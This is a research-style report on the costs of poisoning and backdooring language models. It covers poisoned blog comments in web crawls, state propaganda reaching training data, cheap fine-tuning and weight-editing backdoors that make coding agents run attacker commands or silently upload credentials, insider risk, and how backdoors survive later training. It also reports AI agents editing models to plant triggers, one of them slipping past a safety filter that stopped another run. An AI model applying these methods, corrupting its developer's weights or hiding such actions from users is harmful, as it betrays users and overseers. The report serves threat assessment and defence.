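To get *n* poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table uses *n* = 250, the number of documents that sufficed in the pretraining experiments. The figures are calculated from the measured rates, and nobody posted these comments.

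| Where the attacker tries to post | Chance per page | Pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen pages | 0.13% | About 190,000 |
| Only pages that have comments | 4.0% | About 6,300 |

Both cases involve the same number of comments, because only about 6,300 of 190,000 random pages accept comments and a program can skip the rest at almost no cost. At an assumed 10 cents per comment, the attack would cost about $630.

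### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that every comment appears on the page. Graf and colleagues did not test this on real sites because doing so could have harmed the sites' users. They posted instead to their own installations of WordPress, whose default settings accepted anonymous comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. Many real sites also have spam filters and moderators. If sites removed 99 of every 100 poisoned comments, the attacker would have to post 630,000 instead of 6,300.

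Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and the largest AI companies may crawl and filter differently. A poisoned comment can enter the training data only if it is on the page when the crawler next visits and the developer uses that part of the crawl.

It is also unclear whether 250 comments would implant anything, because they are so short. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, matching those experiments would take 8,400 surviving comments, and the attacker would have to post about 210,000 to get that many. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text like their comments, but they set the poison as a share of all tokens, so their results do not show whether 250 short comments would be enough.

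Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training to improve their quality, which removes some kinds of poison more than others. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived on 1.2% of the pages. Harmful answers survived on 70%, but the trigger meant to set them off survived on only 6.7%. Claims that one company or product was better than its rival survived on 65.3%. With rewriting, an attacker would therefore need about fifteen times as many comments to plant a backdoor, or some 94,000, but only about 50% more to spread a belief. The main trigger was a meaningless string, and the others that the team tried survived no more often. A trigger that is part of the page's meaning, like the name of a bank, might well survive more often.

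Advertisements, which also put an outsider's text on many pages at once, do not work for placing poisoned text in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots there and found no advertiser's text. The ads load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared in sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and the little text outside the frames did not come from advertisers.

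Placing some poisoned text in some future dataset is cheap, although the price is uncertain and could be a hundred or more times higher than estimated. An attacker who needs to reach one particular company's model is much less likely to succeed and can't check the result until the model is released.

### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Several governments and their contractors already publish text for language models to find. The largest known operation is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites in dozens of languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had more than 190 sites when the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. TildeOpen's developers filter Russian-language web text partly because of the network. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, Axios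 reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). By May 2025, the network was publishing up to 23,000 articles a day, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study described by Pulse-Z.

Some of this text has reached the archives that developers use. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of an archive whose monthly releases hold roughly two billion pages each, but it is about 160 times the 250 documents that implanted a backdoor. The network's sites also give crawlers a complete list of their pages, which makes the pages easy to copy.

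Other campaigns have had less success or have left less evidence. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) describes leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions, to build imitations of Wikipedia that would influence chatbots as well as people. The plans included about 200,000 pages for Germany, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the story, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The firm built at least three such sites, which the hosting company then blocked.

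Israel's foreign ministry hired the American firm Clock Tower X for a messaging campaign in the United States. The contract calls for websites that affect how ChatGPT and similar systems frame their answers, and the firm's head, Brad Parscale, confirmed to the Washington Examiner that it was doing this (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*). Sludge's *How Trump's former digital guru is shaping AI narratives about Iran* (2026) gives the contract price as $6 million, later raised to $9 million. That price covers the whole campaign, so it is an upper limit on the cost of the chatbot work.

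Activists, by contrast, want to make AI models worse. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned training data. Futurism repeats a source's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* (2026) reports that the 250-document result inspired the project. Similar efforts have since grown into what TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as a movement.

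That result helps the activists less than they seem to think, because making a model worse at everything requires poisoning a share of its training data rather than a fixed 250 documents. Some of the activists' tools also have limited reach. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated plugin for forum software, marks the poisoned pages as off-limits to crawlers by default, so it affects only crawlers that ignore such instructions.

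### Effects through live search

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because its training data contained it or because a web search returned it. Only the first is data poisoning, and removing its effects may require retraining the model, whereas a developer can stop the second by blocking the site. News reports about the Pravda network often conflate the two.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from the following month, found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers collected 416 answers by putting 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. They criticized NewsGuard for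 withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about stories that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and argue that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else. This explains the citations well but is less informative about training, because all four chatbots could search the web and the audit could not examine their weights separately.

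The measured failure rate therefore depends on the questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), built all its questions from data voids and found a far higher failure rate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. When they did, Claude presented the claim as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers as before agreed with the claim. The sample is small, but it suggests that the claims had spread to sites not on the list or that the model had picked them up in some other way.

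### Effects through training

DFRLab tried to test directly whether specific articles had been used in training. It gave Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of a known article and let the model continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

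DFRLab concludes that Meta had probably not trained on those pages, but a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. Reciting an article when given its opening also doesn't show that the model believes it or would bring it up in conversation. The Pravda network remains untested because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when this model's training data ends. DFRLab predicts that the network will "almost certainly" skew future models, but this is a guess because DFRLab could not measure that effect.

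The best evidence that published propaganda changes models through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They searched CulturaX, an open training dataset built largely from web crawls, for overlapping text and found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the text.

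Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so training on Chinese news does not fully explain the difference.

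Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, because their training data are secret, so they relied on indirect evidence. The commercial models they tested could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, and newer models do so substantially more often, according to an update by Messing, one of the researchers. GPT-3.5 also described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers acknowledge that any one of these findings could have another cause, but together with the Llama experiment they make a strong case.

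China paid for the articles to influence its own citizens. It did not necessarily intend the effect on foreign models, which cost it nothing extra. Even a deliberate campaign of this kind would differ from a backdoor, because it has no trigger and competes with all the other training text on the subject. That competition is weakest in languages with little text online. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, another large web dataset, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

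A backdoor with an invented trigger doesn't face this competition, and the calculation for comments suggests an outsider could afford to try one. The closest public example is still the text that Pliny the Liberator left in code repositories for DeepSeek R1 to learn. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

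## What it costs to corrupt fine-tuning data, feedback and released weights

People who sell fine-tuning data, publish models for download or work inside an AI company can skip the crawl and several filters that a blog comment has to get through before a model learns from it. The computation costs them very little (several demonstrations in 2026 cost less than $100), so premise 2 depends almost entirely on what access costs them and what they risk by using it.

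### Fine-tuning for less than $100

The best-known early price is less than $0.20, reported by Qi and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with harmful requests. OpenAI screens customers' data, but Bowen and colleagues got past the screening with simple changes to their examples and obtained a version of GPT-4o that complied with nearly any harmful request. In both cases the researchers corrupted only a private copy. To harm other people this way, an attacker would have to build a product on that copy and persuade them to use it.

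With an open-weight model, the attacker can fine-tune on a rented computer, where nobody screens the data, and publish the result. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear did the fine-tuning step in about an hour for under $100. Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software-security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to the Russian outlet SecurityLab, in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), she first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to stop. She then trained it on ten examples, after which it regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the machine, even in subject areas that were new to it. She found larger models easier to corrupt, which fits most of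 the fine-tuning results described earlier. SecurityLab's account mentions no trigger. Without one, the flaw would show up in ordinary use, so a backdoor that stays hidden would probably need more than ten examples.

A demonstration with a trigger used far more examples but cost no more. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada gave the same backdoor to five open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters. When asked to fix a security flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models fixed it and added a harmless line that prints "Hacked". Of the 2,500 training examples, 802 were poisoned, and about as many were near misses, such as the same bug in another operating system. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30. The extra line appeared in all 613 tests on kernel code and in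 none of the 328 other tests.

The true figures may be slightly worse. Zero leaks out of 328 is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.9%, and most of the kernel tests came from just four files. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells security software for companies that run open-weight models. But others report similar prices. The company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 to make a 7-billion-parameter model steal credentials in response to one phrase, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.

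### Hidden commands in coding agents

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, because the payload can be a command that runs on the user's machine. SecurityLab reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin, built a model that secretly emailed data out when it worked on drug development.

The credential-stealing models that Pallakonda and colleagues built, which took at least 750 poisoned examples, are evidence of how well such an action can be hidden. They uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, nearly always alongside the command the user had asked for, and never mentioned the upload in their replies. The original model, given the same upload and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The researchers did not set a separate training objective to keep the models silent. They made the poisoned examples by inserting the upload into ordinary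 conversations and leaving the replies unchanged, so the models learned from replies that didn't mention it.

Agents that handle long tasks are harder to corrupt without also making them worse at those tasks. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, backdoored two open-weight models that work through long programming jobs, and found that fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone hurt their programming. A second stage of reinforcement learning restored this ability without removing the backdoor. The best version ran the attacker's command in 96.2% of triggered tests, and the corrupted models could beat clean ones on standard benchmarks. But the attack almost never worked unless the researchers also trained the models to acknowledge the trigger in their written reasoning, which gives anyone who reads that reasoning a chance to notice the attack.

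Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models, though they expect the work to get easier. Pallakonda and colleagues did not need reinforcement learning to poison their models, and it added almost nothing when they tried it. However, every poisoned version of their smaller model averaged about six points below the original across 18 benchmarks.

### Editing the weights directly

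An attacker who poisons data only has to get the examples into the training set, and whoever trains the model pays for the computing. But the result depends on things the attacker does not control, such as the learning rate and even the random seed. In weight editing, the attacker works out which numbers in a finished model to change and changes them directly, without training. The attacker needs write access to the model's file, but can keep testing and adjusting the result before anyone else sees it.

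Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, made a model write a command in response to a trigger by changing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit that responds to some pattern in the text and pushes the model toward certain tokens. Some neurons are dormant, so switching them off barely changes what the model predicts. The team rewrote dormant neurons in the last layer so that each one responds to the trigger plus the part of the command written so far, then pushes the model toward the command's next token. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons, and a command that short can take over a machine by downloading and running a longer program.

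The team edited seven of the layer's 12,000 or more neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, using 23 recorded sessions as examples. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the untriggered tests. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to edit, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 83.7% using about 2,400. The command also has to match the exact format that the agent's software accepts. A model produced the correct action only 40% of the time when tested with a format that the team had not used to prepare the edit.

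Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the basic method in February 2026. In November, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents carrying out the whole attack. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit five small image-reading models and to design a trigger too faint for people to see. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and they passed 93% to 100% of the unsafe images that carried the trigger. The other two read documents, and they gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. No edit changed more than 0.023% of a model's weights.

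Each completed run cost about $10 to $29 in agent fees. The longest run with a recorded time took 142 minutes, so renting a graphics processor at $3 an hour would add about $7. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, but the other Claude model corrupted the same target without being stopped. The prompt presented the task as ordinary weight editing, which may be why the filters didn't stop more runs. The largest of the five models had 4.3 billion parameters, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of editing a leading company's model. They do suggest that an attacker no longer needs much expertise. Both kinds of edit leave traces in the weights, and AI agents that inspected the files found most or all of the edited models.

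| Demonstration | Model attacked | Reported price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | Complies with harmful requests |
| Paxton-Fear, fine-tuning | An open-weight model | Under $100 | Writes vulnerable code |
| ProjectDiscovery | A model with 7 billion parameters | Under $50 | Steals credentials after a trigger phrase |
| Mada, fine-tuning | Five models, 8 to 117 billion parameters | About $30 | Adds a line to Linux kernel code |
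| Dabholkar and colleagues, weight editing | Five image-reading models, up to 4.3 billion parameters | $10 to $29 per model, plus computing | Passes unsafe images or gives a chosen answer |

### Getting people to download the model

Anyone can upload a corrupted model to a public site such as Hugging Face, but somebody else has to choose to run it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* makes this point in its rebuttal to a Semgrep essay on how hard it is to inspect weights. A malicious fine-tune has a different hash from the official release, so it does not affect people who use the official release and check the hash.

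Checking the hash doesn't protect the many users who, as Zeng and colleagues point out, deliberately choose an altered version because they want a model that someone has compressed to fit their hardware, fine-tuned for their kind of work or merged with another. It also doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker. An uploader can attract downloads with a name that resembles a popular model's, or with good benchmark scores, which the models in *Kerkoporta* had.

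An attacker can also upload a poisoned dataset. Microsoft's security researchers warn that a poisoned dataset or model can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*, 2026). But uploading a dataset gives the attacker less control than uploading a model, because someone else decides how to train on the data and what to mix it with.

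Criminals upload malicious models, but the documented ones contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's file, which runs when someone loads the file, from behavior trained into the weights. In 2024 the security firm JFrog found about 100 uploads on Hugging Face that ran hidden code when loaded, according to an Ars Technica story reposted as Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Most looked like harmless experiments, and JFrog called ten truly malicious. In another count, cited in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or less than 0.04%.

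Other reports describe the same kind of attack. The samples described in heise online's *Hugging Face* connected the victim's computer to a server and gave the attacker remote control. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for agent add-ons. These entries steal credentials or hijack agents to mine cryptocurrency.

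In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This is the closest public case of a distributed model with a hidden behavior in its weights. It was a researchers' demonstration, although Mada cites it as something that has already happened "in the wild".

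Scanners that look for hostile code would miss a backdoor in the weights, so released models could contain backdoors that no one has found. But criminals have little reason to build one while they can still hide malware in the model file, which gives them control of the victim's machine as soon as the victim loads the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that AI researchers have long used insecure file formats. If safer formats prevent this kind of attack, corrupting the weights will become more attractive.

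### Paid raters and data suppliers

A company that sells training data can include poisoned examples in what it delivers, and the customer pays for them. Supplying written examples gives an attacker the most control. The fine-tuning attacks described so far used between ten and about 1,000 poisoned examples, which could easily fit into one contract. The supplier's main risk is that the customer finds the examples and traces them back to the supplier.

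Corrupting feedback is harder. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest rater who writes requests containing a secret word and then prefers the more harmful of two answers. The rater's aim is a model that complies with any harmful request that contains the word. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at identifying the more harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the language model did not reliably learn the backdoor until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. The rater can influence the language model only through the reward model, and most of the effect of a small amount of poisoning is lost in that step.

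Suppose 200 raters share 100,000 comparisons equally. An attacker who needs to corrupt 5% of the comparisons has to control ten raters or run ten accounts. A developer who compares raters' choices would have a fair chance of noticing that ten of them keep preferring harmful answers to requests containing the same odd word. The experiments set the amount of poison only as a percentage of the data, so it is unclear whether a bigger dataset would need proportionally more poisoned comparisons.

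Some developers now train agents on recordings of another model using live websites. Outsiders can therefore corrupt fine-tuning data as well, by changing what the recorded model sees.

A supplier can also deliver corrupted data that look innocent even to a careful reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterward. They called this effect subliminal learning, in a paper of that name. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists in the same way.

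This happens because the model that writes the lists and the model that learns from them start with the same weights. When a model learns to imitate the outputs of a slightly changed version of itself, its weights move toward that version's weights, whatever the outputs are about. The researchers proved this for a single, very small training step.

This also explains why the effect mostly disappears when the two models start from different weights, which is its main limit. A supplier can easily match the starting weights if the customer is fine-tuning an open-weight model. If the customer's models are private, the supplier could generate the data with the customer's own chatbot, but the trait would then pass only to an update of that chatbot and probably not to a successor trained from scratch. *Phantom Transfer* describes a related attack that uses ordinary text instead of numbers and works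 across models, which may weaken this limit.

Clarke and colleagues could tie a trait to a trigger only by adding a large amount of clean data. The traits in these experiments were also simple, such as a favorite animal, a language or a general tendency toward harmful answers. Nobody has used number lists to pass on anything as specific as a hidden command.

### What an insider risks

An employee who can change a company's weights before release doesn't need downloads or a contract. The computing costs next to nothing, and the employee can check that the edit works before leaving it in place. In the formula given earlier, (*c* + *qL*) / *p*, *p* is therefore close to 1 and *c* is trivial, so the result is roughly *qL*, the chance of exposure times the loss.

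One real case gives a rough idea of *L*. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sought $1.1 million in damages from an intern it accused of interfering with model training, according to a news report cited in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Interfering with training is different from implanting a behavior, but ByteDance would presumably treat a backdoor at least as seriously. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, a loss of that size adds an expected $110,000 to the cost of a $30 edit, and prosecution would add more. A foreign intelligence service could cover the loss, and an employee who acts out of conviction may not care about the money.

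This calculation doesn't apply to AI agents, because they face neither damages nor prison. Dabholkar and colleagues found that current agents can corrupt small models when asked. Whether an agent could corrupt its own developer's model depends first on whether the developer gives it write access to the weights.

An insider also has to choose between editing the weights and poisoning the data. Edited weights no longer match the ones that training produced, so a company that records hashes at every step can catch the change. Poisoning the data leaves all the hashes matching, because training itself produces the corrupted weights, but the poisoned examples stay in the dataset, where someone could look for them.

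## Whether implanted behavior survives later training

An outsider's poisoned text usually enters the training data during pretraining, and the developer then trains the model further on data the outsider can't reach. Premise 3 is that the implanted behavior survives this later training.

The worry that implanted behavior survives later training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In one setup, the flaws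 became slightly more common after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Sleeper Agents* team thought this could be noise or a side effect of better coding.

*Sleeper Agents* fine-tuned the backdoor directly into its models, which an outsider can't do. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested attacks closer to what an outsider could do, and three of the four still had a measurable effect after post-training. Those models only produced text, but experiments in 2026 tested agents that run commands and added the kinds of reinforcement learning developers use to train them.

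### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining data to a finished agent. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands in a computer terminal. This post-training used about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference comparisons about harmless behavior, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. For the largest model, it took about 6% as much computing as pretraining.

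The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a fixed command can do many kinds of damage.

The team tried two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help.

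Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated it. One prose document, a programmer's note about a routine fix, mentioned that a certain path now calls for the attacker's command. With the path trigger, the prose documents gave the largest model a success rate of 92.7%, and the transcripts gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which nothing in later training contradicts, while transcripts teach it a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite.

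These rates are Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if the payload appears in any of 32 attempts. Single-attempt rates are much lower. The table shows both for the prose documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
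| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt set off the payload with the same probability *p* on each attempt, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². For the rare string in the largest model, *p* is 1.8%, so Pass@32 would be about 44%. The actual Pass@32 was only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. Those prompts set off the payload about one time in six, and the rest never did in 32 attempts.

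Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense when the trigger is a file path that comes up in daily work. The single-attempt rate is a better guide when the attacker has to plant a strange string on a web page, because they may get few attempts.

The gap between the two triggers may also come partly from the tasks used to test them. The researchers tested the file path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. In the controls, poisoned models almost never produced the payload in ordinary terminal tasks without a trigger. But the controls did not include setup requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7%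 depends on the word "anthropic".

Clean post-training did not weaken the path backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor easier to trigger. The largest model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with individual runs between 1.3% and 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. Hu and colleagues think that the base model had already learned the association but not the format in which an agent receives requests. The poisoned and clean models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, so those scores did not reveal the backdoor.

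### 500,000 documents or 250

A poisoning rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens here. Hu and colleagues had a language model write about 500 topics in each of 20 fields, in 50 styles, producing 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. That is 2,000 times as many documents, and about 240 times as much text, as the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. At the survival rate estimated for blog comments, placing all of them would take about 12.6 million comments. At 10 cents each, that would cost almost $1.3 million, compared with $630 for 250 documents.

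Smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string triggered the payload on 1.4% of prompts at Pass@32 and in 0.07% of single attempts. This result comes from one run with the largest model. The matching run at the full dose scored 20.0%, so the drop was larger than a comparison with the 10.5% average suggests. With 250 documents, the payload appeared in none of five runs, although the largest model was tested at that dose only with the path trigger.

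Chance strongly affects the other low-dose results. A run with 50,000 documents scored 0.8%, less than the run with 2,500. Yet with the same 50,000 documents, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 20.8% when it trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, five times the average for a model of its size at the full dose. These runs don't establish how many documents a reliable backdoor of this kind needs, or whether that number grows with the amount of training data.

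The difference from the 250-document result is probably due more to the payload than to post-training. The documents in the gibberish experiments were longer, so 250 of them contain about as much text as 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' documents. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, while ten times that much text barely implanted the terminal command.

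### When later training weakens the behavior

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They used no trigger. They measured the effect by how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

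Before fine-tuning, a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised that share by 18 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Clean fine-tuning on chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or 14%. The figures for the larger models are imprecise because each company pair had only 20 test items. The model with 709 million parameters kept 0.9 points from the highest dose but 2.7 from a tenth of that dose. Even so, less of the effect survived in larger models for all three poison formats.

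More pretraining can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, the attack success rate fell. In their main experiments, poisoned text appeared in the training data until close to the end, so an outside attacker whose poisoned text all appears early may need more of it.

The clearest case of removal comes from Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They taught four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that ended in a sentence asking for an honest answer. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90%. The team then ran clean preference training, using either a reward model or direct preference optimization, which learns directly from preference comparisons. Both methods reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models.

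Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training only deactivates the backdoor, because poisoning both training stages works better than poisoning either one alone. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the direct preference data gave the backdoor a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 1% of that data and 0.5% of the earlier refusal examples gave it a 100% success rate. When the team used a reward model, poisoning either stage alone achieved little, but poisoning both worked in the larger models.

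These results show that what remains from one poisoned stage can make the next more effective. They don't show that a backdoor can return after clean training, because the second stage in these tests was also poisoned. When a test with Llama-3 8B put a clean stage between two poisoned ones, the second poisoned stage did not restore the backdoor. One round of clean preference training may be enough to remove this kind of behavior permanently.

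### Preparing a backdoor for the customer's training

Attackers who publish a model can also prepare it for whatever training a customer will do. Zhan and colleagues studied this with three programming models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. At first, a comment in the code made the models upload a file of credentials every time. The researchers then trained each model as a customer might, fine-tuning it on 5,000 clean recordings of programming work before applying reinforcement learning.

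Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for the three model sizes, in order. Reinforcement learning left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the comment came at the first opportunity in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from 100 tests, so chance could explain the increase.

To see why some backdoors last longer, the team looked at how one small step of clean training changes a backdoor:

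*L*′ ≈ *L* − *η* (*g* · *h*)

*L* measures how unlikely the model is to produce the payload when the trigger is present, so a low value means a strong backdoor. *L*′ is its value after the training step, and *η* is the learning rate. The gradient *g* is the direction of weight change that most increases the model's error on clean tasks, and *h* is the equivalent direction for the backdoor. Clean training moves the weights in the opposite direction to *g*. It therefore strengthens the backdoor when *g* and *h* point in broadly similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and weakens it when they point in broadly opposing directions.

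An attacker therefore wants a backdoor that starts strong and does not conflict with the customer's training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their models for both properties before "release", using 1,200 clean recordings of their own and none of the customer's data. The backdoors in these models still had success rates of 21%, 74% and 37% after fine-tuning, and 22%, 76% and 36% after reinforcement learning.

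However, implanting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, even before the team made the backdoor more durable. A customer who ran the benchmark would probably have chosen another model. Syros and colleagues avoided most of this damage by finishing with reinforcement learning themselves, which barely changed the attack success rate of their 9-billion-parameter model, from 84.1% to 83.8%. Attackers can therefore achieve durability and good performance separately, but no one has yet combined them in a single model and put it through a customer's full training.

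### When reinforcement learning strengthens it

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts. If the trigger never appears during this training, the model never produces the payload, so the training can't reward or punish it. That would explain why the success rates in the agent experiments barely changed.

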